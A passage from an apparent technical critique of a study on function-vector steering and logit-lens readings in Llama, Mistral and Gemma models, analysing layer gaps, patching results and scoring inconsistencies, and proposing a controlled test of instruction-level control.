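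| Mistral base | Capitalise | 0.071 | 0.06 |
| Mistral instruct | Capitalise | 0.333 | 0.26 |

The two scores for past tenses are tied at 1.000 on both Mistral models. The gap reverses in six of the 66 remaining combinations, so its usual direction is a strong tendency but not universal. Most of these reversals are small, though, and the lens has an advantage because it gets ten guesses while the model writes a single answer.

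### The claims that survive

The tendency itself is robust. In reply to the objections about scoring, Nadaf could point out that top-10 accuracy is already a lenient measure for the lens. If the imbalance depended on the low threshold of 0.10, it should shrink when the threshold rises. Instead it grows, even when average steering has to compete with the lens's best template. Leaving out sentiment flip, the counts are:

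| Threshold for both scores | Best-template steering: steerable only / decodable only | Mean steering: steerable only / decodable only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 / 2 | 9 / 5 |
| 0.20 | 20 / 0 | 16 / 1 |
| 0.50 | 29 / 0 | 21 / 0 |

The same number is harder to reach on one measure than on the other, so the exact counts mean little. But steered models clearly give correct answers far more often than the lens finds them in unsteered runs. The results still fit poorly with the original prediction that the lens would often find answers where steering fails.

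The size of the steerable-only group is less certain. The three first-letter cases depend heavily on scoring, and hypernyms on Llama base don't meet the study's own rule for steerability. Synonyms on Mistral instruct have a lens score of 0.091, less than a percentage point below the threshold. The remaining five cases are capitals on Llama base and Mistral instruct, and colours on Llama base, Gemma instruct and Mistral instruct. In these five, steering raises average accuracy by 25 to 67 points under identical scoring, while the lens score never exceeds 0.071. These gaps are too large for scoring or selection to explain, but they cover only two kinds of question.

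The colour cases also suggest that the vector may only prompt the model to name a colour, while the model's ordinary knowledge determines which one, such as "yellow" for a banana. If the unsteered model were already likely to name a colour, its top ten tokens would probably include most of the eight or so possible answers, including the right one. The lens's failure therefore suggests that the unsteered model isn't about to name any colour.

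Comparing steered accuracy with lens readings from unsteered runs can't settle the stronger claim that steering works through a channel the logit lens can't detect. That claim holds only if the lens misses the answer in the same run in which the vector produces it. Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs, and the results differed among these five cases. The lens score never rose above 0.078 for capitals on Llama base, but it reached 0.918 for colours on Mistral instruct.

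## Where task information appears across the layers

Nadaf also supports the instruction view with an argument about timing. Function vectors work best when added at early layers, but answers appear in the logit lens only at late ones. Nadaf puts the gap at more than 20 layers and attributes it to the many steps the model needs to carry out an instruction. Both the size of the gap and what it implies depend on which layers one compares.

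### Extracting, adding and reading

Researchers extract a function vector at one layer, add it at the same layer or another, and look for the answer at every layer. The last position contains nothing about the demonstrations until attention heads bring that information there, so the vector has to be extracted after they have done so. Once added, the vector works mainly through later layers, so its effect depends on which layers remain. Whether the answer can be read at a given layer depends on the decoder, and the logit lens can read it only if it is in the form that the unembedding uses.

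Nadaf extracts a separate vector at each layer and adds it at that same layer. If layer 2 scores badly, the vector may contain too little task information, or layer 2 may be a bad place to add any vector. Hendel and colleagues also extract and insert at the same layer. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) follows their method, averaging each layer's activations over 100 prompts with 60 demonstrations each. It inserts each average at the same layer while the model runs on a query without demonstrations, and keeps one layer per task. Todd and colleagues build a single vector from heads in several layers and add it at each layer in turn, so only their sweep isolates the effect of the insertion layer.

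The earlier toy model, in which a layer turns "hot" into "cold" if the entry $t$ is 1, shows why it matters where $t$ is set. Suppose the model has six layers and layer 4 does the conversion. Setting $t$ to 1 after layer 1, 2 or 3 makes the model output "cold", and the logit lens shows "cold" from layer 4 onwards. Setting $t$ to 1 after layer 4 changes nothing, because no remaining layer uses it.

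All three early layers give perfect accuracy, so calling one of them the best is arbitrary. The gap between the best layer for adding the vector and the first readable layer is one, two or three layers depending on that choice, although the mechanism is the same. The last layer at which the vector still works is more informative, because it shows where the model uses the vector.

In real models, an answer can become readable late for several reasons. To name a capital, the model has to bring information about the country to the last position, find the capital and express it in the form the unembedding uses. Training rewards only the final output, so it doesn't directly favor holding the answer in that form at intermediate layers. The first layer where the answer is readable is therefore only an upper limit on where it becomes available. The answer may be present earlier in another form, as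 the probe's partial success with capitals at layer 2 of Llama base might suggest.

### The fall in late layers

Todd and colleagues found that function vectors work best in early and middle layers, and they usually add them about a third of the way through the model. Nadaf's average best layers are at a similar depth on Llama and somewhat deeper on the other models:

| Study | Model | Layers | Layer for adding the vector | Share of depth |
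|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues (usual choice) | GPT-J | 28 | 9 | 32% |
| | GPT-NeoX | 44 | 15 | 34% |
| | Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11 | 34% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| | Llama 2 70B | 80 | 26 | 33% |
| Nadaf (average best layer) | Llama-3.1-8B base | 32 | 11.4 | 36% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 32 | 11.5 | 36% |
| | Mistral-7B | 32 | 13.2 | 41% |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 21.3 | 51% |

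In Todd and colleagues' sweeps, the effect falls sharply to near zero after the middle layers. The drop comes about two-thirds of the way through GPT-J, around layers 20–25 of 40 in Llama 2 13B, and after layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. It is sharpest in the largest models, partly because their accuracy is higher before the drop. Adding the vector at layer 26 raises Llama 2 70B's average accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%, while GPT-J reaches only 57.5% at layer 9, its best-known setting.

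This fall is good evidence that the vectors work through later layers. The direct effect is the same whichever layer researchers add the vector to, and it is the only effect when they add the vector after the last layer. If the direct effect were enough to produce the right answers, adding the vector at the end would work as well as adding it early. Todd and colleagues make the same argument and conclude that the vector triggers nonlinear computation in the middle layers.

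Function vectors differ from the word offsets that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick described in 2023, which reportedly work best at later layers and do little or nothing at early ones. If so, some added vectors still work at late layers, and the drop in function vectors' effect there reflects something about function vectors in particular.

The exact layer where the fall occurs is harder to interpret. The residual stream usually grows longer with depth, and each layer normalises its input, so a vector of fixed length makes up a smaller share of the input to later layers. Some of those layers might still perform the task if the vector were longer. Todd and colleagues add their vectors at their original length. Nadaf tries multipliers from 0.5 to 5 and extracts each vector from the same layer where it is added, which should reduce this problem.

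In the late layers of a run with demonstrations, the last position may already contain the answer. Averaging over prompts about different countries then mixes their answers together, so a vector extracted there could fail even though every run contained the correct answer.

The fall in accuracy is also less uniform for tasks that only require the model to pick out part of the prompt, such as the first item in a list. On GPT-J, Todd and colleagues describe accuracy on these tasks as fairly flat across layers, although it often peaks in the middle layers. On Llama 2 70B, accuracy often falls at around layer 48, as it does for other tasks. In GPT-J, accuracy therefore depends strongly on layer most clearly when the model has to produce a word that isn't in the prompt.

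### How large the gap is

Nadaf's headline result, that steering peaks at layers 2–8 while answers become readable at layers 28–32, comes from four tasks chosen for a figure. In the study's appendix, the best layer for steering, averaged over tasks, is later than layer 8 on every model and halfway through the model on Gemma, although some individual tasks average as early as layer 5. The median gap between the steering peak and readability is 12 layers and the maximum is 26, so a gap of more than 20 is near the top of the range.

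The individual cases that Nadaf reports show how much the gap varies:

| Task and model | Average best layer for adding the vector | First readable layer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense, Llama instruct | 13.8 | 24 | about 10 |
| Plural, Llama base | 8.0 | 24 | 16 |
| Country capital, Llama instruct | 5.2 | 30 | about 25 |
| Country capital, Llama base | 6.5 | none | undefined |

A layer counts as readable here if the logit lens has an average top-10 accuracy of at least 0.10. No layer meets this threshold for capitals on Llama base, so the median leaves out this case and others like it, which are the ones that make the study's result surprising. Nadaf also presents capitals on Llama instruct as steerable but not decodable, but the lens reaches 0.333 on it in the study's main results.

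The headline figure is larger partly because it uses the layers where readability peaks. Answers first become readable at layers 22–36, depending on the task and model, and readability peaks later, at layers 28–42. These layer numbers aren't directly comparable across models, because layer 28 is close to the end of Llama but only two-thirds of the way through Gemma.

Ties affect the other end of the gap. Six of the eight plural templates on Llama base reach an accuracy of 1.00, probably at several layers and strengths. The best layer then depends on the tie-breaking rule, as in the toy model. Keeping the earliest tied layer would make the gap larger than keeping the latest.

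A better comparison would use the last layer at which steering still works well. Todd and colleagues found that the effect drops sharply at about 50–65% of the depth of the larger Llama 2 models. In a 32-layer model, that would be layers 16–21, a few layers before plurals and past tenses become readable on Llama at layer 24. This is a rough estimate because it combines different models and kinds of vector, but it suggests that steering can stop working shortly before the answer becomes readable, even if the best layer for steering is much earlier.

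The gap also doesn't measure how long the vector takes to take effect, because Nadaf reads the answers from unsteered runs, where the model's own prediction becomes readable at layer 24. With the vector added, the answer could become readable earlier or later.

Even a gap measured within one run would support only part of the instruction view, because it would show that later layers process the vector but not whether the vector contains an instruction or an answer. In the altered toy model, where $t$ always produces "cold", the vector contains a fixed answer in an unreadable form, but researchers would still have to add it early and would see "cold" only after a later layer had converted it.

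### Heads that carry the task

Todd and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time, which gives more direct evidence of where a model picks up a task from demonstrations because it shows where each head normally acts. The most influential heads are mostly in the middle layers, though in GPT-NeoX they are somewhat earlier, in layers 10–20 of 44.

No single head has a large effect. Replacing the output of the strongest head raises the probability of the correct answer by an average of about 5.3 percentage points in GPT-J, 4.7 in Llama 2 7B and 3.7 in Llama 2 70B. Larger models use more heads for the vector, from ten in GPT-J to 100 in Llama 2 70B. The task information therefore reaches the last position through several heads, and probably over a range of layers.

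In GPT-J, the ten strongest heads attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations. Induction heads behave similarly. When a token appears for the second time, an induction head attends to whatever followed it the first time, which helps the model continue a repeated sequence. Todd and colleagues tested for this behavior by giving the model random tokens in the pattern "A B … A" and measuring how strongly each head attended to B from the second A.

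Three of the ten heads had high scores (0.49, 0.56 and 0.31). Other heads in the group attended to the answers in demonstrations but didn't show the induction pattern on random tokens. Induction heads therefore seem to contribute to function vectors, but copying what followed an earlier token can't explain everything the vectors contain.

The three induction heads are in layers 8, 12 and 24 of GPT-J. The one in layer 24 acts well after the point where adding the whole function vector stops working. Its average output can't contain the right answer for each input, so it may help by making words of the right kind more likely. This would be enough to raise the probability of the correct answer in the spoiled prompts, but not to produce correct answers by itself.

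Nadaf's best vector for capitals on Llama base comes from layer 4. If the heads that carry the task are in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B too, this vector contains little or none of their output. It could still work because Nadaf's prompts already name the task, so the vector may only have to make the model answer immediately. A layer-4 vector that worked equally well on the bare prompt "France →" would be much better evidence that the model had identified the task by that layer.

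### From where a vector works to where information is

Adding a vector at layer 9 can make a model perform a task even if the model doesn't normally represent the task at that layer. Todd and colleagues' vector for GPT-J is a sum of average head outputs, including some from layers 12 and 24, which the model hasn't computed when it reaches layer 9 in an ordinary run. Adding this sum at layer 9 creates a state that the model never reaches by itself, but the later layers can still use it.

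Todd and colleagues justify moving these outputs by pointing out that nearby layers share a common space, but layers 9 and 24 aren't close. They also tried adding each head's average output at its own layer. On zero-shot prompts, this worked about as well as the usual vector for most of the six tasks, though accuracy was lower for French and higher for past tenses. The later layers evidently still work when the information arrives at a very different layer than usual. A sweep with the usual vector therefore shows at which layers the model can use the information, and these may come well before the layers where the information is normally present.

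A vector may even act through a part of the model that is inactive in ordinary runs. In the toy model, suppose the entry $t$ is zero on every ordinary prompt, including prompts with demonstrations, so the layer that responds to $t$ has no effect and the model finds antonyms through other entries. Setting $t$ to 1 would still turn "hot" into "cold", and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model represents the antonym task in $t$. Nadaf cites a 2024 paper by Makelov, Lange and Nanda as showing that steering can work through such "dormant pathways", which are separate from where the information appears to be encoded.

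This risk is smaller for a mean-difference vector at its original strength, because the vector is computed from activations at the same layer in real runs and points in the direction that demonstrations move them on average. Multiplying it by 5 takes the model further from those activations. Even at the original strength, the vector combines everything that differs between the two sets of prompts, so successful steering doesn't show which part of the difference the model uses.

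If an averaged vector from a layer fails to steer the model, that isn't evidence that the information is missing from that layer. Late in a forward pass that will output "Paris", for example, the last position clearly contains the answer, but an averaged vector from that layer may be useless for steering.

### Where patching recovers accuracy

Nadaf uses activation patching to support the layer results. For each task and model, Nadaf selected up to five pairs of templates and compared a run with the vector from the prompt's own template ("clean") with a run using a vector from another template ("corrupted"). Nadaf then exchanged activations between the runs at each layer and measured how many patched outputs were correct. The study describes the layers with high accuracy as overlapping substantially with the best layers for steering:

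| Model | Average best layer for adding the vector | Layers where patching recovers accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 11.4 | 12–18 |
| Llama instruct | 11.5 | 24–32 |
| Mistral | 13.2 | 14–22 |
| Gemma | 21.3 | 22–36 |

In all four rows, the average best layer is below the patching range. The gap is less than one layer in three rows but more than 12 layers for Llama instruct, and the appendix acknowledges that these ranges are distinct. The headline claim that steering peaks at layers 2–8 fits even less well, because those layers don't overlap with any of the patching ranges.

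A bigger problem is that the corrupted runs often lose little accuracy, so patching has little to restore. Vectors from one template usually work nearly as well on another. For antonyms on Llama base, average accuracy is 0.738 with a vector from the same template and 0.744 with one from a different template. A patched run can therefore be correct because both original runs were correct, in which case its success is not evidence of where the model uses the vector.

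The low scores are also hard to explain. Patching the last position after the last layer gives the same next token as the run that supplied the activation, because of the last-layer identity. The best score over all layers should therefore be roughly as high as that run's accuracy, except for answers longer than one token. But for English to Spanish on Llama base, patching gives zero accuracy at every layer, even though each template's own vector reaches between 0.56 and 0.94 and vectors from other templates average 0.656.

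Several other combinations have the same mismatch. With steering, Gemma instruct names the right capital for 98.2% of prompts, but patching recovers no accuracy. On Gemma base, steering reaches 0.897 for Spanish and patching again gives zero. Nadaf interprets zero recovery on reversed words and sentiment as a sign that the model has no localised computation for these hard tasks. But patching also gives zero on tasks where steering works very well, which suggests that the patching procedure itself can fail.

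The samples also appear to have been smaller than described. Nadaf reports testing each pair of templates on 50 examples, which would give accuracies in steps of 0.02. But the scores for individual tasks include 0.07, 0.13, 0.47, 0.73, 0.87 and 0.93, and every one matches a multiple of 1/15 after rounding, which is consistent with tests of 15 examples. If each score is also the best result over several layers and template pairs, as seems likely, chance could have raised it considerably.

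Even where patching gives high accuracy, the evidence for a specific location is weak. For capitals on Llama base, Nadaf reports a peak of 0.87 at layers 12–18 and an average of 0.722 over all layers and template pairs. If no result exceeds 0.87, at least about two-thirds of the results must be above half the peak to produce that average. Layers 12–18 are only seven of the model's 32 layers, so patching must also work at many others.

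## Whether a steered run shows the answer in its later layers

If a function vector causes later layers to compute the capital of France, "Paris" should become readable somewhere between the layer where the vector is added and the output. Nadaf tested this by applying the logit lens to steered runs. The vector made almost every answer readable on some tasks, but on others the lens decoded almost no answers even though steering succeeded. The last-layer identity seems to rule out this second result.

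### Large changes on Mistral, small ones on Llama

The biggest changes were on Mistral instruct. With the template "Color association: {X} corresponds to", top-10 accuracy rose from 0.012 to 0.918, which matches a rise from one object in 85 to 78. Nadaf also gives the largest rise at any layer and in any template for 11 tasks on this model:

| Task | Lens, unsteered, best layer | Largest rise with the vector | Steered accuracy, mean |
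|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.326 | +1.000 | 0.780 |
| First letter | 0.174 | +1.000 | 0.722 |
| Past tense | 1.000 | +1.000 | 0.895 |
| English to Spanish | 0.989 | +0.989 | 0.798 |
| Plural | 0.711 | +0.989 | 0.982 |
| Hypernym | 0.140 | +0.965 | 0.435 |
| Object colour | 0.071 | +0.918 | 0.688 |
| Synonym | 0.091 | +0.614 | 0.367 |
| Capitalise | 0.333 | +0.250 | 0.088 |
| Country capital | 0.056 | +0.078 | 0.265 |
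| Sentiment flip | 1.000 | +0.050 | 0.095 |

For past tenses, the logit lens already decoded every answer at its best layer without steering. A rise of 1.000 must therefore come from another layer or template, where the lens went from decoding none of the answers to all of them. The vector may make the answer decodable at an earlier layer, or it may only help with templates that the model wouldn't otherwise have answered.

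All eight or so possible colours fit in the top ten, so a vector that made every colour likely would put the correct one there. The results for antonyms and past tenses are better evidence than the colour result that the model has found the specific answer to each input, because nearly every input in those tasks has its own answer.

On Llama base, the highest reading for capitals in any steered run was 0.078, which matches seven of 90 countries, compared with five without the vector. The highest reading for first letters was 0.035, or three of 86 words. Yet the best steered accuracy was 0.88 for capitals and 0.46 for first letters.

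### Two proposed mechanisms

Nadaf infers that function vectors work in two ways. On Mistral they are "representational", meaning they write information about the answer into the part of the residual stream that the unembedding reads. On Llama and Gemma they are "modulatory", meaning they change which positions the attention heads attend to, or which parts of the perceptrons become active, without changing anything the lens can detect.

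But a head that attends to a different position also writes something different into the residual stream. Suppose a vector at layer 4 makes a head in layer 20 attend to "France", and a perceptron in layer 24 then produces "Paris". The lens would not show "Paris" at layer 10, but it would have to by layer 32 if the model predicts "Paris" as the next word. The answer therefore becomes readable under both mechanisms, though it can appear earlier under one than the other.

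The Mistral side of the hypothesis has a problem too. Mistral's vectors, like the others, are the same for every input and decode to few correct answers, so its later layers must also compute much of the answer. By the last-layer identity, we should also expect large rises wherever steering succeeds, so the puzzling results are the low readings on Llama.

### The conflict with the last layer

Nadaf's models always output the highest-scoring token. If a steered model starts its answer with the right capital in 88% of runs, the lens must rank that token first at layer 32 in those same runs. The lens's top-10 accuracy at that layer must then be at least 0.88, but Nadaf reports a maximum of 0.078 over all later layers.

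The two figures seem to come from different sets of countries, but they still conflict. An accuracy of 0.88 on 50 test countries is 44 correct answers. Even if the model failed on the other 40 countries in the list, 44 correct first tokens would give a lens reading of at least 44/90, or 0.49. Only seven countries were readable, so the lens must have missed at least 37 of the 44 correct answers.

The capitals task on Mistral instruct has the same problem. The best template reached an accuracy of 0.54, or 27 of 50 countries, and that accuracy would require a reading of at least 0.30. The reading could be at most 0.134, which is the unsteered peak of 0.056 plus the largest rise of 0.078. The first-letter task on Llama base is weaker evidence of a conflict, because a stray letter in the output could count as correct.

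There are at least four ways to reconcile the numbers:

- The answer may come after the first token, where steering gets credit for it but the lens doesn't look. A steered model might write a quotation mark or a line break before "Paris". However, the demonstrations behind the vector place the capital immediately after the prompt, so the vector should encourage the model to do the same.
- The lens may have checked the wrong version of the token, such as "Paris" without the space before it.
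- The steered readings may have left out layer 32, despite Nadaf's description.
- The readings may come from different settings than the best-case accuracy of 0.88. If Nadaf took the lens readings at a strength that didn't steer the model well, they describe runs in which the model often gave the wrong answer.

The unsteered results suggest that at least part of the problem has nothing to do with the vectors. On two tasks, the lens finds fewer answers than the model actually writes on every Llama and Gemma model, but not on Mistral:

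| Model | Spanish: accuracy without steering | Spanish: lens | First letter: accuracy without steering | First letter: lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 0.56 | 0.420 | 0.17 | 0.000 |
| Llama instruct | 0.64 | 0.477 | 0.27 | 0.047 |
| Gemma base | 0.61 | 0.432 | 0.45 | 0.105 |
| Gemma instruct | 0.62 | 0.307 | 0.41 | 0.081 |
| Mistral base | 0.59 | 1.000 | 0.23 | 0.233 |
| Mistral instruct | 0.60 | 0.989 | 0.11 | 0.174 |

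All six models translate into Spanish about equally well, but the logit lens decodes nearly every answer on Mistral and less than half on the others. Excluding sentiment flip, the lens scores below unsteered accuracy in 16 of 44 combinations on Llama and Gemma, and in one of 22 on Mistral. Nadaf attributes this same division between model families to two steering mechanisms, but here it appears without a steering vector.

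Differences between tokenizers could explain this division. Mistral's tokenizer normally adds a space before any text it encodes, but the Llama 3 and Gemma tokenizers don't. Code that encoded each answer as written would therefore look for the right token on Mistral but the wrong one on the other models. Nadaf describes encoding each answer with and without a space and using "whichever produces a valid first token", but both versions are usually valid. Vocabulary size might also matter. Mistral has about 32,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 for Llama and 256,000 for Gemma, so more of its words begin with a short fragment that other words share. Such a fragment may be more likely than a whole word to appear in the top ten.

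Neither explanation covers every case. Nadaf says the lens checked capitals with the space on all three families, and the unsteered lens finds 93.3% of capitals on Gemma base. The low reading for capitals on Mistral instruct is also unexplained. Nadaf lists an open-source codebase among the study's contributions but gives no link to it, so the conflict is unresolved.

### The three supports for two mechanisms

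The abstract on the ICML website says the difference between model families is "corroborated by three independent signals": the lens changes, activation patching and the lengths of the vectors. Each signal is weaker evidence than Nadaf suggests.

How much steering changes the lens reading depends on which cases one compares. Nadaf's examples of vectors that leave no trace come from tasks selected because the unsteered lens scored low on them. If the lens failed to show those answers for a technical reason, it would probably fail in steered runs too. The large changes on Mistral include tasks such as past tenses, where the lens already worked well. Nadaf gives figures on both Llama base and Mistral instruct only for capitals and first letters. The effect of steering on first letters differs greatly between the two models, but steering barely changes the reading for capitals on either. Nadaf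 treats capitals on Mistral as an exception and accepts that individual tasks may use different mechanisms within one family.

Nadaf also found that the size of the lens change correlates with steering accuracy across tasks on all six models:

| Model | Correlation between largest lens rise and steered accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama base | 0.844 |
| Llama instruct | 0.818 |
| Gemma base | 0.726 |
| Gemma instruct | 0.524 |
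| Mistral base | 0.683 |
| Mistral instruct | 0.883 |

The Gemma instruct figure isn't statistically significant (p = 0.080), although the main text says that all six are. If vectors worked on Llama without affecting the logit lens output, the two Llama correlations would have no obvious reason to be among the highest. Correlations don't depend on scale, so the changes on Llama could still be small. But the pattern fits a simpler explanation, that steering produces more correct words on some tasks than others and the last layer reflects this in every model family.

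Nadaf reports a mean patching recovery of 0.275–0.295 on Llama and 0.101 on Gemma instruct, and interprets this as vectors acting at particular layers on Llama but more diffusely on Gemma. Under the hypothesis, however, Llama and Gemma should behave alike and Mistral should differ. Mistral's means, 0.220 and 0.177, fall between those of the other two. The families look even more alike when the revised study's best-layer scores are averaged over the tasks that have one, with means of 0.59–0.64 on Llama, 0.49–0.60 on Gemma and 0.49–0.59 on Mistral. The patching scores are also unreliable, since they are zero on some tasks where steering works very well.

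The third piece of evidence is the correlation between a vector's length and how well it transfers to other templates. It is positive only on Mistral instruct, at 0.132, and between −0.089 and −0.013 on the other five models. Length therefore accounts for only 1.7% of the variance in transfer accuracy on Mistral instruct, and the positive correlation doesn't extend to Mistral base, where it is indistinguishable from zero. Nadaf also multiplied every vector by strengths from 0.5 to 5 and kept the best result, which would compensate for much of the difference in length.

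### Steering vectors in other studies

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trains steering vectors by reinforcement learning and adds them throughout the model. These vectors alone recovered the mathematical performance of fully fine-tuned models. The paper uses the logit lens to examine how each vector affects token scores, but with more caution about later layers. It acknowledges that these layers may transform the signal, so the lens can conflict with the vector's actual effect, and it recommends probes and causal interventions as further checks.

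Measuring how steering shifts the residual stream at the last layer is a more direct way to trace the signal. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) does this for trained reasoning vectors on the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B. Vectors added at most layers shift the final state, which the unembedding reads, in similar directions on average. A vector added at the last layer produces a different shift. This finding doesn't refute Nadaf's result for capitals, because an average over many inputs would hide a shift towards "Paris" in one run and "Rome" in another. The trained vectors also change how the model reasons, which is a different task from retrieving a single word.

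*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a finding that seems to contradict Nadaf's more directly. A measure based on the logit lens predicted which concepts could be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models, and which layers were best for steering, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.92. The paper proposes that a steering direction must give high weight to the target token when projected through the unembedding. This makes sense for a vector that promotes one fixed word but not for a function vector, so each finding may hold for its own kind of vector, although the two conflict as general claims about steering.

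### An experiment to separate the mechanisms

A useful experiment would first correct how the lens is applied. Researchers would take only steered runs that give the right answer and apply the lens at every layer, at the position where the model is about to write that answer. They would keep the vector and strength that produced the answer and track the exact token the model wrote. The last layer must rank that token first in every run, so a failure would point to an error in the code. The informative result would be the earliest layer at which the answer enters the top ten, compared across model families on the same tasks.

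This would show when the answer appears, but not how the vector produces it. Nadaf proposes patching individual attention heads as the next step. Nadaf's preliminary study, a post that the forum LessWrong rejected, patched antonym runs on Llama. Replacing any one of the residual stream, the attention output or the perceptron output recovered over 95% of accuracy, so this result gives no reason to prefer attention over the perceptrons.

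A sharper test would control where the heads attend. For each prompt, researchers can record how much attention every head gives to every position, with and without the vector, and then impose one set of attention weights on the other run. They can also subtract the added vector just before the final normalisation, which removes most of its direct effect but leaves the response of the later layers. The mechanisms in their pure forms make different predictions:

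| Run | If the vector redirects attention | If the vector writes the answer directly |
|---|---|---|
| Steered, with attention weights from the unsteered run | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays high |
| Unsteered, with attention weights from the steered run | Accuracy rises | Accuracy stays low |
| Steered, with the vector subtracted at the end | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls |

The second row matters because imposing the wrong attention weights could lower accuracy simply by disrupting the model. If the steered weights alone make an unsteered model answer "Paris", disruption can't be the explanation. If accuracy stays high in both the first and third rows, the vector probably works through the perceptrons. Researchers could test this by holding the perceptrons' internal activations at their unsteered values. Nadaf's hypothesis makes no clear prediction for that case because it gives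 perceptrons a role in both mechanisms.

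## How to test control at the level of instructions

An intervention controls a model at the level of instructions if it changes which task the model performs, whatever the input. With an antonym vector, the model should answer "hot" with "cold" and "early" with "late", even if none of these words were used to make the vector. An intervention at the level of tokens makes certain words more likely on every input. Both can raise accuracy, so a test has to tell them apart.

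Neither a steering score nor a logit lens reading can show by itself that a vector controls the model at the level of instructions. A vector that just made all capital cities more likely could still score well, and one that the lens decodes as nonsense may carry an instruction, an answer in another form, or only noise.

### Ruling out a fixed preference for certain words

Antonyms make a good test case because they work in both directions. Let $s(y \mid x)$ be the score that the model gives to the word $y$ after the prompt "x →". For "hot" and "cold", define two margins:

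$$m_{\text{hot}} = s(\text{cold} \mid \text{hot}) - s(\text{hot} \mid \text{hot})$$

$$m_{\text{cold}} = s(\text{hot} \mid \text{cold}) - s(\text{cold} \mid \text{cold})$$

A margin is positive when the model scores the antonym higher than a repetition of the input word. If the unsteered model tends to repeat the input word, both margins are negative.

Suppose the vector only adds a fixed amount $b(y)$ to each word's score. The margins then become $m_{\text{hot}} + \beta$ and $m_{\text{cold}} - \beta$, where $\beta = b(\text{cold}) - b(\text{hot})$. Their sum stays the same, so if both start negative, they can't both end up positive. A vector that makes both positive must therefore have an effect that depends on the input. This argument still holds after the final normalisation, which can't change the sign of a margin.

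A vector could pass this test without being specific to antonyms. If it only discouraged repetition, the model might write "cold" after "hot" because the two words often occur together. Ruling this out requires comparing the vector with others.

### Building the test

Researchers with 200 antonym pairs could use 50 to make the vector, 50 to choose the layer and strength, and 100 for the final test. Both words of a pair should stay in the same group, because a demonstration of "hot → cold" reveals the answer to "cold →".

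Other studies extract and test their vectors on separate data. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) used 40% of each dataset to make a vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% for testing. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) divides 60 pairs per task into 20 for extraction and 40 for evaluation, using three different splits. Nadaf's sentiment-flip task has 60 pairs, but the study describes 15 inputs for extraction and 50 for testing, so at least five must appear in both groups.

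The prompt templates should also be split, with some used to make the vector and others to test it. The main test should use prompts that don't name the task, such as "hot →". If the prompt already asks for an antonym, the vector may only have to make the model answer immediately. A multiple-choice version would be a harder test, because Opielka and colleagues found nearly orthogonal vectors for open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

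The function vector then competes with four others:

| Vector for comparison | What it contains | What follows if it works as well as the function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | no information about the task | any disturbance of this size makes the model answer |
| Synonym vector, from the same words and layout | another task | the function vector may only prompt a related word |
| Vector rebuilt from the function vector's top tokens | a preference for certain words | favouring those words is enough |
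| Vector from demonstrations with shuffled answers | layout and kind of answer, but no rule | the function vector may only set the kind of answer |

All five vectors should have the same length. The right length depends on the model, since Nadaf's vectors average 9.7 in length on Mistral base, 20.5 on Llama base and 283 on Gemma base. Researchers should also use the same 50 pairs to find the best layer and strength for each comparison vector. Otherwise the function vector could perform better only because it was tuned more. They should test more than one random direction, because a single one may happen to be unusually harmful or harmless.

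An answer should count only if it comes first in the output. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) is stricter and requires the correct answer to have the highest probability after the vector is added. But strict scoring can count acceptable or unfinished answers as errors. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (2026), Pham, Segeler and colleagues examined 41 answers scored as wrong on an antonym task. In 26 cases the model had given a synonym of the listed answer, such as "bad" for "evil", or a prefix such as "un-" that could have become a valid antonym. Counting only the other 15 as errors raised accuracy to 0.96. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by listing all acceptable answers in advance and letting the model finish the word.

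The final step is to apply the logit lens to the steered and unsteered runs at the position immediately before the answer, and look for the exact token that the steered model wrote. The last layer must rank that token first in the steered run. If it doesn't, the code or the choice of token is wrong, and the readings from earlier layers can't be trusted.

### Reading the results

The function vector controls the task at the level of instructions if it makes both margins positive on most unseen pairs, produces correct antonyms in new wordings and clearly beats all four comparison vectors. If it succeeds only in the wordings used to create it, it still controls the task, but narrowly. If the synonym vector produces as many antonyms as the function vector, the function vector's instruction is probably closer to "give a related word". The instruction view is best supported if the synonym vector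 produces synonyms on the same prompts, because the choice of vector then determines the task.

The lens readings also help show how the vector works. If the answer enters the top ten several layers after the vector is added, later layers probably computed much of the answer. If it appears immediately, the activation must already have favoured the right word, and the vector added only a little. If the answer isn't readable until the last layer, the model doesn't express it in the unembedding's form until then. This last result doesn't weaken the evidence for control, which comes from the model's behaviour on new inputs.

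### What 44 correct answers out of 50 show

Nadaf's best-known score, 0.88 for capitals on Llama base, means 44 correct answers out of 50. The Wilson interval is a standard estimate of the range of true accuracies that fit such a result:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed accuracy, $n$ is the number of examples and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0.88$ and $n = 50$, the interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.94.

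That calculation assumes Nadaf fixed the layer and strength in advance, but 0.88 is the best result from a search. Eight strengths at each of 32 layers would make 256 settings, twice the number the study's totals imply.

A cautious correction divides the permitted 5% error among all 256 settings, which widens the interval to roughly 0.62–0.97. Even the lower end is far above the unsteered accuracy of 0.08, so the search can't account for the vector's effect. The search does matter for close comparisons, such as with the model's accuracy of 0.84 after five demonstrations. Researchers don't need this correction if they test only one setting on a fresh test set.

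Fifty examples are enough to distinguish a vector that works from one that doesn't, but too few to rank two that both work. Suppose the function vector gets 44 of 50 countries right and a comparison vector gets 40. Only the countries where one is right and the other wrong help to rank them. If the function vector is right on six of these and the comparison vector on two, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time.

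### Reliability across models

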